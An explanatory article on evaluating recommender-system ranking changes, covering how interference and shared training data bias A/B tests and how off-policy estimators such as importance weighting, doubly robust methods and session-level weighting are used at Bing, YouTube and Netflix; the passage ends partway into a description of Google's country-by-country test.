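# Counterfactual policy evaluation on recommender platforms, and why A/B tests can mislead

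## What an A/B test measures and what a platform wants to know

A recommender system is software that selects, from a very large stock of items, the few that each user of an online platform sees. It fills the feeds of Instagram and Facebook, orders the titles on the Disney+ homepage and chooses the videos in short-video apps. The companies that run these systems change them constantly. They might give more weight to comments and less to clicks, push down clickbait, or limit how many videos from one creator can appear in a row. Before releasing such a change, a company needs to estimate what would happen if it applied to everyone. The methods for doing this are called counterfactual policy evaluation. The "policy" is the rule that decides which items each user sees, including any boosts, demotions and limits. "Counterfactual" refers to the outcome that nobody observes, since a platform cannot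 run the same month both with and without the change.

Platforms usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the new version or the current one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. Few methods are better for testing a change to the colour of a button. Changes to a recommender are harder to test because showing people an item affects what they do next, what creators make and what data the recommender later learns from. The difference in outcomes between the two groups can then be a poor predictor of what would happen after a full launch.

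### How a feed comes about

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, chooses which videos to show. When someone opens the app or swipes, the phone sends a request to a server. The system first narrows billions of videos to several million candidates, a step called retrieval. For each candidate, models then predict how long the viewer would watch and whether they would like or share the video. The system combines these predictions into a single score, with weights based on the platform's business goals. It ranks the candidates by score and sends the top 10 to 20 to the phone. A typical user is shown about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more.

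The number of items at each stage varies by product. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a public explainer updated in June 2026, covers posts from accounts a user follows. A lightweight model picks about 700 of these posts, and the system computes a final relevance score for about 500. Many platforms add a last re-ranking step that adjusts the order for diversity, fairness or revenue.

A new policy can enter at any of these points. For example, *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) uses a simplified scoring formula: score = α₁ × (predicted chance of finishing the video) + α₂ × (predicted time spent on it). Raising α₂, a single number in the code, moves long videos up the feed and changes what millions of people see.

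An item has had exposure once it appears on a viewer's screen. The word also means the total amount that an item or a creator is shown. The platform logs how each viewer reacted, and the log becomes training data. *DRanker* (2026), a paper on the ranking model behind the Disney+ homepage, describes a daily process that samples users' interactions, keeps several months of history and produces hundreds of millions of training examples. The engineers retrain the model several times a week. The logs hold reactions only to what the old model showed, so a video without clicks may be dull or may never have appeared.

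A feed whose recommender is retrained on user behaviour is a closed loop, meaning a system whose outputs shape the behaviour that later becomes its own training data. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) models a feed as three linked parties (users, creators and the recommender), each with an internal state that changes over time. A user's state tomorrow depends on the state today and on today's recommendations: xᵘ(t+1) = fᵘ(xᵘ(t), yʳ(t)), where x is the state, y is an output, and u and r stand for user and recommender. Similar equations hold for creators and for the recommender itself.

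Viewers respond to what they see by watching longer or closing the app. Creators respond to the views they get and drift towards formats that earn more of them. The recommender responds to the logs, which record both the viewers' behaviour and the creators' new output. Viewers also affect one another indirectly. One signal that Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* lists for predicting how long a person will watch a short video is the number of times other people have watched it to the end. If one group of users starts finishing a video, it becomes more likely to appear in the feeds of people outside that group.

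### The test and the launch

A hypothetical platform carries live streams and recorded videos. Its engineers notice that people stay longer when a host answers their messages, so they write a new policy that ranks small live streams higher. They randomly assign half of the users to the new policy (the treatment) and leave the other half on the old one (the control). After two weeks, the treatment users average 52 minutes a day and the control users 50. The measured difference, the treatment average minus the control average, is +2.0 minutes a day.

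The standard argument for reading the measured difference as an effect of the policy uses potential outcomes. For each user i, Yᵢ(1) is the minutes that user would spend under the new policy, and Yᵢ(0) is the minutes under the old one. The effect on that user is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), which nobody can compute because each user is under only one policy at a time. But an experiment can estimate the average effect, because random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance. The control group's average therefore estimates what the treatment group would have averaged under the old policy. With enough users, the measured difference is close to the average of Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) over everyone.

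Writing Yᵢ(1) assumes that user i's minutes depend only on the version user i gets. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens, 2017) uses the more careful notation Yᵢ(zᵢ; z₋ᵢ), where zᵢ is 1 or 0 according to the version user i gets, and z₋ᵢ is the list of versions all the other users get. The assumption of no interference is that changing z₋ᵢ makes no difference, so Yᵢ(zᵢ; z₋ᵢ) = Yᵢ(zᵢ; z′₋ᵢ) for any two lists z₋ᵢ and z′₋ᵢ. Interference occurs when one user's outcome depends on which versions other users get.

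The statistician David Cox introduced the assumption in 1958, and in 1980 Donald Rubin made it part of what statisticians now call the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. SUTVA also requires that the treatment has the same effect however a person came to receive it, so that "the new version" is one definite thing. A recommender may violate this requirement too. As Sigerson and colleagues point out, an algorithm that trains on incoming data keeps changing even when no engineer touches it, so the version users see on the last day of a test may differ from the one they saw on the first.

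What the platform wants to know is the launch effect: the outcome if everyone had the new policy minus the outcome if everyone had the old one. Research papers call it the global or total treatment effect. In the same notation,

launch effect = average over all users of [Yᵢ(1; all others 1) − Yᵢ(0; all others 0)].

If the version one person gets doesn't affect anyone else, the list after the semicolon is irrelevant and the launch effect equals the ordinary average effect, which the A/B test estimates well. If people do affect each other, the launch effect and the ordinary average effect can differ.

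On the invented platform, users affect one another because a host can answer only so many messages. During the test, treatment users crowd into the small streams and take up the hosts' time. Control users in the same streams get fewer replies than before and leave a little earlier. Suppose the average would be 50.5 minutes if everyone had the old policy, and 51.0 if everyone had the new one and competed for the same hosts. The launch effect is then 51.0 − 50.5 = +0.5 minutes. The test gave +2.0, which is 1.5 minutes too high and four times the true effect.

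*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) splits this kind of error into a gap for each arm. The treatment users did better in the test than they would after a launch, by 52 − 51.0 = 1.0. The control users did worse than they would have with no test running, by 50 − 50.5 = −0.5. Subtracting the control gap from the treatment gap gives an error of 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5. A third of it comes from the control group, whose policy did not change but whose users shared the platform with the treatment.

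### Why a bigger test does not cure it

Enlarging the treatment group seems a natural remedy, and companies already do this through staged rollouts, releasing a change to growing shares of users while watching for harm. To see what a staged rollout would show on the invented platform, suppose the crowding grows in proportion to the share of users on the new policy.

| Share of users on the new policy | Treatment average (minutes) | Control average (minutes) | Measured difference | Average over all users |
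|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 50.5 | – | 50.50 |
| 10% | 52.8 | 50.4 | +2.4 | 50.64 |
| 50% | 52.0 | 50.0 | +2.0 | 51.00 |
| 90% | 51.2 | 49.6 | +1.6 | 51.04 |
| 100% | 51.0 | – | – | 51.00 |

The measured difference shrinks as the rollout proceeds, which is a useful warning of interference. Han, Li and colleagues (2022) build a statistical test on this idea in *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation*, because without interference the difference should stay roughly constant from stage to stage. They expect it to fall where users or sellers compete for something scarce, and to rise where people encourage one another, as when friends' comments prompt more comments. Zheng and Zhao recommend a stage with an even split for a similar reason, and consider it a closer but not exact approximation to the full launch.

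In the table, raising the treatment share brings the measured difference only slightly closer to the launch effect of +0.5. Even with 99% of users on the new policy, the difference would be about +1.5, because the few remaining control users are then at their most crowded. No treatment share makes the two equal. The launch effect is defined by the numbers in the top and bottom rows of the table, and a test that runs both versions side by side produces neither. The platform could compare the overall average before and after the rollout, but then a school holiday or a rival's outage would count as part of the effect.

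Following a single user also accounts for the missing 1.5 minutes. With half of users on the new policy, switching one more person adds 2.0 minutes to that person's day (the direct effect) and takes a total of 1.5 minutes from everyone else (the indirect effect). *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) proves that when each user gets the new version independently at random, the rate at which the population's expected outcome changes with the probability of treatment is the sum of these two effects. The A/B test measures only the direct effect. In this example the sum, +0.5 minutes, equals the launch effect because crowding grows linearly, which isn't guaranteed on real platforms.

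The +2.0 is the right answer if the engineers want to know what a single user gains by being on the new policy while half of the others are on it. Sävje and colleagues show that, in a large randomised experiment with limited interference, the usual estimators come close to the average effect of switching one unit while the rest stay as the experiment has them, though the usual confidence intervals may be too narrow. They distinguish this from the all-or-nothing effect, which is the same as the launch effect and which nobody can reliably estimate under equally weak assumptions.

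An A/B test can also underestimate a new policy, making a good change look mediocre. Zheng and Zhao argue that this often happens on recommender platforms because a small treatment group cannot produce benefits that require scale. Creators have no reason to adapt to a rule that reaches 1% of their audience, and a new kind of video may never gather enough viewers to take off. Whether a test overestimates or underestimates a policy depends on the mechanism, so no standard correction factor exists.

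### For whom, over what period, compared with what

Medical researchers have had a similar problem with trials whose exact question was unclear. They address it by specifying an estimand, a precise description of the effect a trial is meant to measure. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which gives guidance on reporting randomised trials, lists five attributes of an estimand, including the population, the treatment groups and the endpoint. For a change to a feed, most of the difficulty is in specifying whom the effect applies to, over what period, and what the change is compared with.

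A launch affects everybody, but a test includes only the people who use the platform while it runs. Heavy users are therefore over-represented, which Sigerson and colleagues call activity bias, and someone who opens the app once a month may not appear at all. Users who join after the launch cannot be in the test. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025) makes the general point that a test's sample may differ from the population the company had in mind, so an effect found in the sample may not hold for that population. A test that randomises viewers and measures their watch time also leaves out the effect on the people who make the videos, although a ranking change may matter most to them.

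Sigerson and colleagues report that tests typically last three days to three months, while platforms care about results over a quarter or a year. The standard problem in their paper is to predict, from seven days of clicks, likes and comments, how a ranking change will affect the number of daily users over six months. Some effects take longer to appear than an ordinary test lasts, such as people gradually learning to ignore a certain kind of notification. To keep measuring after releasing a change, a platform can use a holdout, a group of users who stay on the old version. This extends the measurement period but does not remove interference, because the holdout users still share the platform with everyone else.

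The invented platform's engineers wanted to compare the new policy with a world in which nobody had it, but they compared it with users who had to share hosts' time with the treatment group. The groups can affect each other in other ways too. Creators compete for a limited number of views, and if both arms train the same model, each arm's data changes what users in the other arm see. Researchers call the error from this shared training shared-data bias or symbiosis bias. Jeunen (2023) argues in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* that competing models usually learn from pooled data, so the conditions for an unbiased A/B test seldom hold.

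The invented platform might want to know how many more minutes a day everyone who uses the app in the coming year would spend on it over that year if all of them had the new policy than if none did. The test measured the extra minutes, over two weeks, of people who happened to open the app in those weeks, compared with people who were using the same app without the new policy. Both questions are sensible, but a careful analyst can answer the second exactly right without learning much about the first.

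Platforms can also try to answer the first question without running a new experiment. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data logged under another policy, typically by giving more weight to past recommendations that the new policy would also have made. *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference* (2025) frames A/B tests in a similar way, treating the launch effect as the difference between two policies, "treat everyone" and "treat no one", and the experiment's random assignment as the policy that produced the data. Existing logs have a large practical advantage, since the platform can use them to evaluate a bad idea without exposing users to it. But they record how viewers and creators responded to the old feed, and those responses may change under a new policy.

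## Estimating a new ranking policy from old logs: YouTube and Netflix

Suppose a feed has one slot and two videos that could fill it. Over 1,000 visits, the current policy chose at random, with probability 0.9 for video A and 0.1 for video B, and showed A 900 times and B 100 times. Viewers clicked on A 45 times (5%) and on B 8 times (8%), for an overall click rate of 5.3%. The engineers are considering a policy that shows A on 20% of visits and B on 80%. The log contains reactions to both videos, but not in the new policy's proportions, and off-policy evaluation tries to correct for that difference.

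### Importance weighting

The usual correction is importance weighting, also known as inverse propensity scoring. A propensity is the probability with which the old policy chose the item it showed. Let x stand for the context of a visit (who is watching, when, on what device), a for the item shown and q(x,a) for the average reward from showing a in context x. The old policy picks a with probability π₀(a|x) and the new one with probability π(a|x). The new policy's expected reward in context x is then

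Σₐ π(a|x) × q(x,a) = Σₐ π₀(a|x) × [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] × q(x,a).

The right-hand side has merely multiplied and divided by π₀(a|x), but it is now an average over items drawn from the old policy, and the log is a sample of exactly those. Putting the logged rewards rᵢ in place of the unknown q gives

estimate = (1/n) × Σᵢ rᵢ × π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ).

In the example, every view of A gets a weight of 0.2/0.9 = 0.22, and every view of B a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8. The weighted clicks come to 45 × 0.22 + 8 × 8 = 74, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.074. This is the correct click rate, because 20% of 0.05 plus 80% of 0.08 is also 0.074.

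Dividing by π₀(a|x) only works if the old policy had some chance of showing every item the new policy might show, a condition called overlap. If the old policy never showed a certain video to teenagers, the log has no teenagers' reactions to it, and reweighting the log cannot supply them. Many rankers always show the items with the highest scores, which leaves very little overlap with any other ranking. Platforms therefore randomise a small part of what they show, known as exploration traffic, and record the probability of each choice.

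Even with overlap, the estimate can be very imprecise. In the example, 64 of the 74 weighted clicks came from eight people, and a ninth click on B would have raised the estimate from 0.074 to 0.082. A common measure of this imprecision is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000² / 6,444, or about 155, so the 1,000 logged views give roughly as much precision as 155 views under the new policy. The 95% confidence interval, 0.030 to 0.118, includes the current rate of 0.053, so the engineers cannot yet conclude that the new policy is better.

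### Making the estimate steadier

One remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of views, which gives the self-normalised estimate. Suppose B had by chance appeared 110 times in the 1,000 visits, with the same click rates. The plain estimate would rise to 0.080. The weights would sum to 1,078, and dividing by that would bring the estimate back to 0.074.

Another option is to cap the weights. A cap of 5 stops a few views of B from dominating the estimate, but in this example it also lowers the estimate to 0.050, below the current feed's click rate. Capping reduces variance but adds bias, and the right cap depends on how much data there is.

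Engineers can also avoid weights altogether by training a model to predict the reward r̂(a,x) of any item in any context, and averaging its predictions over what the new policy would show. This is the direct method. If the model predicts 5% for A and 6% for B, the estimate is 0.058. The doubly robust method starts from those predictions and adds the weighted average of the errors the model made on the log:

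estimate = (1/n) × Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) × r̂(a,xᵢ) + wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̂(aᵢ,xᵢ)) ], where wᵢ is the importance weight.

The model's prediction for B's 100 views was 2 percentage points too low, so the correction is 100 × 8 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.016, and the total is again 0.074. The method is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the propensities or the reward model is right.

It may not be much more precise. With perfect predictions of both click rates, the standard error in the example falls only from 0.0226 to 0.0218, because whether a given person clicks is mostly chance. Jeunen (2025), in *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*, also warns that practical gains from doubly robust methods are not guaranteed. He uses meta-analysis, the statistics of pooling medical trials, to combine several estimators according to how their errors correlate. He tried this on data from the Japanese fashion site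 ZOZOTOWN, which had run both the old and the new policy, so the true answer was known. The combined confidence interval was 47% as wide as that of the best single estimator, about what four times as much data would achieve. In his simulations, the combination did badly when it included a slightly biased reward model and the sample reached about a million, because the interval became very narrow around a wrong number.

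### Bing's advertising auctions

The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a version of importance weighting for sample surveys in 1952. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, worked out how to use it on a live platform, the advertising system of Microsoft's search engine Bing. An advertisement had to reach a minimum score, the reserve, to appear above the search results. The team wanted to know what would have happened with higher or lower reserves.

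On each page view in the experiment, the system multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and lay between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. The team collected 22 million result pages over five weeks. To estimate the effect of a different setting, they weighted each page by how much more or less likely its random number would have been under that setting. They checked one estimate by running a second group of pages with reserves about 18% lower. The number of prominent ads, the clicks and the revenue matched the predictions closely. The randomisation itself slightly increased the number of prominent ads and had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

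The team dropped the pages with the largest weights and calculated how far those pages could have moved the answer. In the two-video example, dropping all weights above 5 would remove every view of B. The estimate would be 0.010, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.010 to 0.810, because the 80% of views that go to B might all produce clicks or none. To narrow an interval that is wide for this reason, the engineers need to randomise more widely, whereas if it is wide because the sample is small, they only need to collect more of the same data.

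The team also made accurate estimates over a much wider range of reserves from the same log by comparing how likely each page was under the two settings, rather than how likely each random number was. This works because people who search see the ads but not the scores, and many different reserves produce the same page.

Each question Bottou and colleagues asked was about how the system would have performed "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". They call this the isolation assumption, and they designed the experiment to fit it by randomising page views instead of people. Nobody experienced low reserves for long enough to start ignoring the ads, and advertisers had no separate market to adjust their bids to. The second group of pages was a good check on the weighting, but it shared this design, so it could not have revealed a reaction that takes weeks to build up.

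### When showing a video changes its click rate

B had an 8% click rate when it filled a tenth of the slots. Suppose people tire of it when it fills most of them, and its click rate falls to 5%. The new policy's click rate would then be 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.050. The estimate from the log is still 0.074, because every logged view of B comes from when B was rarely shown. The engineers would expect the click rate to rise by 40%, from 0.053 to 0.074, but it would fall slightly.

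More data doesn't remove the error. With a million logged views, the 95% interval would be 0.073 to 0.075, and the true value would be far outside it. The error arises because the derivation uses the same q(x,a) under both policies, but here q depends on the policy, since the reward from one view depends on what the policy showed on other views. This is interference again, but between views instead of users.

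The choice of method depends on why the fall happens. If each viewer gets bored after seeing B several times, an ordinary A/B test would detect the fall, because treatment users would see B repeatedly. A log in which every view was randomised separately contains few people who saw B that often. If B loses its appeal because everybody has already heard about it from friends, a small A/B test would miss the fall too.

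### YouTube's correction

YouTube used importance weights mainly to train a recommender. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that nominated videos from a catalogue of millions. A separate model then ranked them alongside nominations from other systems. REINFORCE is a standard algorithm in reinforcement learning, which trains software to choose actions that lead to high rewards over time. The algorithm is meant to learn from its own actions, but YouTube's model had to learn from videos that earlier recommenders had picked.

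A simulation in the paper shows why this is a problem. Ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the logging policy shows the worst items most often. Without a correction, the model learns to show each item in proportion to its reward times its frequency in the log. By that formula the best item gets 4.5% of views and two mediocre ones get 13.6% each. When each logged example is weighted by π/π₀, the model learns to choose the best item every time. (Si's weighted training, a proposal for A/B tests whose arms share data, puts weights to a related use.)

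Applying this at YouTube required several compromises. The logs held no propensities, because many systems had supplied the recommendations and some always made the same choice in the same situation. Chen and colleagues trained a second model to estimate how often this mixture of systems picked each video for each kind of user. They also simplified the weight by keeping only the ratio for the current recommendation. A full correction would also include a ratio for every later recommendation, and another for how often the new policy would bring users into the same situation. Leaving these out adds some bias but removes a great deal of noise. The reward covered the following 4 to 10 hours of viewing, but in the logs the old policy had chosen the recommendations during those hours.

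The other difficulty was that YouTube shows a whole page of videos at once, called a slate. There are more than 10⁸⁰ ways to choose 16 videos from a million, so hardly any page in the log would match one that the new policy would produce. The team reduced the problem to single videos by assuming that a viewer interacts with at most one video per page and that the reward from a video doesn't depend on its neighbours. If the model draws K times and gives a video probability π each time, the video appears on the page with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. Training for that outcome multiplies the usual weight by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. With K = 16, the multiplier is about 15.8 for a video with probability 0.001 and 0.56 for one with probability 0.2. The second video already has a 97% chance of appearing, so its lower weight lets the model learn to fill the rest of the page with other videos.

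YouTube tried these changes in live A/B tests lasting several days:

| Change | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on exploration data from 5% of users | +0.07% | not reported |
| Weighting by the single ratio | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Adding the slate multiplier | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Raising the cap on weights from about 20 to about 148 | −0.52% | not reported |

Each successful change became the baseline for the next test, so the effects cannot simply be added up. For the exploration test, the team split users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%. One of the small groups received partly randomized recommendations, drawn from the model's top candidates to avoid inappropriate videos. The team trained a separate model for each small group, using that group's data and the large group's. Otherwise both models would have learned from the same exploration data, and the test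 could not have measured its value.

These results are good evidence that importance weights improve training, but weaker evidence that they work for evaluation, because the team measured the gains with A/B tests and did not publish predictions from the logs for comparison. The test groups were also small, so in most of the experiments nearly all the training data came from the old model's recommendations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that the experiments never isolated the effect of planning ahead. The gains may have come entirely from showing less-exposed videos and better-balanced pages.

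### Weighting a whole session

YouTube kept one ratio per recommendation. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) kept up to ten ratios when training a music recommender on a public dataset of five billion interactions. They treated each unbroken run of recommended tracks as one session. A like was worth 1, listening to the end was worth 0.1, and each later track counted 10% less than the one before it.

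For evaluation they used the step-wise form of importance weighting. If ρₜ is the ratio π/π₀ at step t and rₜ the reward at that step, the estimated value of a session is

average over sessions of Σₜ 0.9ᵗ × (ρ₀ × ρ₁ × … × ρₜ) × rₜ.

This formula can capture some of what single-view weighting misses. If a listener gets bored after hearing the same artist three times in a row, the log contains sessions where this happened, and the formula gives them more weight when the new policy would produce more of them. But the ratios multiply, so each further step in the two-video example divides the effective sample by about 6.4. For sessions of ten views, an effective sample of 155 would require roughly 19 billion sessions.

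For the multi-step form of the direct method, the team trained a model to predict how a listener would react to each track, let the new policy recommend tracks to this simulated listener, and added up the predicted rewards. The doubly robust version corrects the predictions at each step with weighted errors from the log. The team applied all three estimators to their own policy and to two conventional models, one trained to predict the next recommended track and one trained only on tracks that people liked or finished. The average reward per session in the log was 0.5855.

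| Policy | Step-wise weighting | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next track | 1.3065 | 0.5279 | 0.6046 |
| Predicts the next liked or finished track | 1.3317 | 0.5384 | 0.6184 |
| Trained on whole sessions | 1.4677 | 0.5395 | 0.6306 |

All three estimators rank the session-trained policy first, though by only 0.0011 under the direct method. They differ on whether it would improve on the system that produced the log. The direct method estimates the policy's reward at 8% below the logged reward, the doubly robust method at 8% above, and step-wise weighting at two and a half times the logged reward.

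The step-wise figures are hard to believe. A model trained to predict the next recommended track imitates the old system, so it should score close to 0.5855, but its estimate is more than twice that. Matveev and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the cap on the weights and to errors in the estimated propensities. The errors in the propensities are the more likely cause, because the rewards are never negative and so a cap can only lower the estimate.

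The team worked entirely offline, so their estimates have not been checked against a live test. They say the next step is to compare the estimates with A/B results on a short-video platform.

### Netflix's exploration traffic

Netflix has made such a comparison for a narrower question. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a measurement system that several of the company's recommenders use. Each recommender has an exploration module that makes some choices at random and logs the probability of each one, so nobody has to estimate these propensities afterwards. The team doesn't say what share of traffic the module handles.

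The system estimates how much engagement Netflix would lose if it removed an item and the recommender filled that place with its next-best choice. Raw clicks measure this loss poorly, because a popular title in the top position may have an almost equally good substitute. For a single-stage recommender, the team defines a hypothetical policy that matches the real one, except that it takes the second choice whenever the first is the removed item. They estimate the value of both policies with self-normalised weights, position by position, and take the difference.

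The team evaluates the staff-curated rows of titles on the homepage by comparing sessions that included a row with sessions that did not. They divide each session's engagement by the probability that the session would fall into its group, then average each group separately. A row can appear at any of K positions, so its probability of appearing is 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − π_K), where each π is the chance of selection at that position given that the row has not appeared yet. The team then multiplies the result by the share of sessions in which the row was eligible, which distinguishes a row that matters a lot to a few people from one that matters a little to everybody.

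The team checked the row estimates against 11 A/B tests in which Netflix had removed rows and measured the loss. The estimates matched the test results strongly, with an R² of 0.82, and curators can now compare ideas without running a test for each one. Removing one row from a long homepage is a favourable case for weighting, since the log holds many similar pages without that row. An R² of 0.82 also doesn't show whether the estimates are on the right scale, because estimates that were all twice too large could still fit a line closely.

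Judging log-based estimates against A/B tests has a further limit. If a test misses an effect because treatment and control users share a platform, an estimate that agrees with the test misses it too. Good agreement therefore shows that logs can replace some tests, which saves time and money, but not that either method measures the launch effect.

### Rewards that arrive late

Some outcomes, such as whether someone still subscribes six months later, are known only long after a session ends. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (Takehi, Asami and colleagues, 2025) treats a late outcome as a reward that the log records for only some people. The simple solution is to use only those people and give them more weight to make up for the rest. If the outcome is known for one person in ten, a view of B in the two-video example would have a weight of 80 instead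 of 8, and nine views in ten would be ignored.

Using clicks or watch time as a surrogate for the late outcome makes use of every view, but gives the wrong answer if clicks don't track retention. Takehi and colleagues combine this short-term data with the late outcomes. They first predict the late outcome from the person and the item. For every view, they then adjust that prediction using a better one that also takes into account the clicks and viewing time that followed. Where the late outcome is known, they correct for the remaining error. They prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased if the old policy gave every item some chance of being shown in every context, and that using the short-term data reduces noise whenever those data help predict the outcome. The method is for training policies, and it did better than existing methods in experiments on synthetic and real data.

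Their model assumes that whether an outcome is known depends on the person, not on the item shown. This assumption fits a delay that is the same for everyone. It fits online shopping less well because, as they point out, a shop only records purchases of products that people clicked on. The model also handles one decision at a time, while a subscriber's choice to stay for six months may follow thousands of recommendations.

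### Which feedback loops a log can contain

Of the three parties in the closed loop (viewers, creators and the recommender itself), the methods above deal almost only with viewers.

| Method | Viewers | Creators or advertisers | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting single views | No | No | No |
| YouTube's single ratio | Partly: counts 4–10 hours of later viewing, but under the old policy | No | No |
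| Weighting whole sessions | Within a session, if the log has similar sessions | No | No |
| Simulated listener | As far as the model predicts reactions correctly | No | No |
| Late-reward weighting | The later effect of a single recommendation | No | No |
| Bing's equilibrium analysis | Proposed, not carried out | Small changes, active advertisers only | No |

Weighting can in principle represent changes in viewers because a log contains millions of them, with many different histories. But it contains only one population of creators, all working under the old policy. Bottou and colleagues make the general point that a model large enough to include everything would give "a single data point". Overlap also fails if a new policy leads creators to make a different kind of video, as can happen after a large ranking change like Facebook's in 2018. Those videos have zero probability in the old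 log, so no weight can account for them.

Bottou and colleagues proposed a way to include advertisers' reactions. They assume that each advertiser has settled on the bid that gives the best return. Small random changes to the ad scores show how an advertiser's clicks and costs would respond to a different bid, which lets the team work out what a click is worth to that advertiser. The team can then calculate how bids would shift after a small change to the system, and add the effect of those shifts to the direct effect. The calculation covers only advertisers whose ads appear often enough to provide data, and leaves out any who would start bidding because of the change. The method would be difficult to apply to creators, because a platform can in effect vary bids at random but cannot do the same with a creator's decision about what to film.

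Importance weighting evaluates a fixed policy, but a recommender that retrains every day keeps changing. Rawat gives the example of Horizon, a reinforcement learning platform that Facebook used to decide whether to send notifications. Horizon logs the probability of every decision and runs six off-policy estimators on each new policy, so that engineers can choose which policies to test live. A chosen policy then goes to a fraction of users and retrains daily on the data it generates. In the A/B comparison, the new policy at first did no better than the old system, then improved as its own data replaced the old system's data in training. An estimate from the old logs could at best have predicted the initial neutral result.

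## When both arms train the same model: Google's country-by-country test

Unlike an old log, an A/B test can capture the effects of retraining, because the recommender keeps retraining while the test runs. On most platforms, however, the two arms retrain together on one pool of everyone's reactions, which causes shared-data bias. This bias can arise even if no user, creator or host notices the test.

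### How one group's clicks reach the other group's feed

Suppose a platform tests a policy that gives recently published videos extra exposure to half of its users. On Monday morning someone uploads a cookery video. The video's effect on the control group builds up in five steps.

1. The new policy shows the video to 2,000 treatment users on Monday. The old policy, which favours videos with a track record, shows it to 20 control users.
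2. The platform logs all 2,020 reactions. Most viewers swipe past, but people who often watch cookery videos tend to finish it.
3. Overnight, the platform updates its prediction model. In Si's notation, Mₜ = F(Mₜ₋₁, Dₜ₋₁), where M is the model, D is the previous day's data and F is the training procedure. D mixes both groups' reactions.
4. On Tuesday the old policy ranks videos for control users with the updated model. It still gives new videos no boost, but the model now predicts that cookery fans will finish this one, so it rises to the top of their feeds.
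5. Those control users watch for longer than they would have if the old policy had run alone and collected about 40 reactions.

Nearly all of the users who swiped past the video while the model learned who likes it were in the treatment group, but both groups benefited from what it learned. Control users were assigned the old policy throughout, but that policy was learning from the new policy's data, so it was no longer the one the platform ran before the test.

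The influence can also be harmful. If a treatment gives viewing time more weight in Si's scoring formula, long videos make up more of the pooled data. This shifts the model's predictions for both long and short videos, so the rankings change in both arms.

### Putting numbers on it

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, give a simple model of this process. Leaving aside a term for the size of the catalogue, user i's outcome is

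Yᵢ = β(zᵢ) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × γ(zᵢ, zⱼ).

Here β(zᵢ) is the direct effect of the algorithm that user i gets (1 for new, 0 for old). The weight wᵢⱼ is how much user j's data informs user i's recommendations. It is large when the two users watch similar videos and close to zero when they never see the same ones. The last term, γ(zᵢ, zⱼ), is the value of that data when i has algorithm zᵢ and j has algorithm zⱼ. For example, γ(0,1) is what a control user gains from the data of a treated neighbour (a user with similar tastes).

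Suppose that each user's weights on other people sum to 1, and that outcomes are measured in minutes a day. The boost for new videos directly lowers each user's outcome by 1 minute, because people see more bad videos, so β(1) = 49 and β(0) = 50. But data from users who see new videos helps everyone more than data from users under the old policy, so γ(1,1) = γ(0,1) = 3, while γ(0,0) = γ(1,0) = 1. If everyone had the old policy, the average would be 50 + 1 = 51. If everyone had the new one, it would be 49 + 3 = 52, so the launch effect is +1 minute a day.

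In an ordinary test with an even split, every user learns from a mixture of neighbours, whose data is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2 on average. Treatment users average 49 + 2 = 51 and control users 50 + 2 = 52. The measured difference is −1, and the platform rejects a policy that would have added a minute a day. For an even split and weights that sum to 1, the model gives the error as

½ × [γ(1,0) + γ(0,0) − γ(1,1) − γ(0,1)],

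which here is ½ × (1 + 1 − 3 − 3) = −2. Half of it arises because treatment users learn from too many old-policy neighbours, and half because control users learn from new-policy ones.

A staged rollout would not reveal the problem in the usual way:

| Share of users on the new policy | Treatment average (minutes) | Control average (minutes) | Measured difference | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
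| 0% | – | 51.0 | – | 51.0 |
| 10% | 50.2 | 51.2 | −1.0 | 51.1 |
| 50% | 51.0 | 52.0 | −1.0 | 51.5 |
| 90% | 51.8 | 52.8 | −1.0 | 51.9 |
| 100% | 52.0 | – | – | 52.0 |

The measured difference is −1.0 at every stage, so Han and colleagues' check, which tests whether the difference changes during the rollout, would find nothing. Both groups improve as the share grows, and only the average over all users shows that the change is good.

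### The country test

Brennan and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, looked for this effect in a live experiment on "a large industrial recommender system" with millions of users. The treatment boosted recently published content and covered 25% of traffic. They assigned it by country, so everyone in a given country had the same version.

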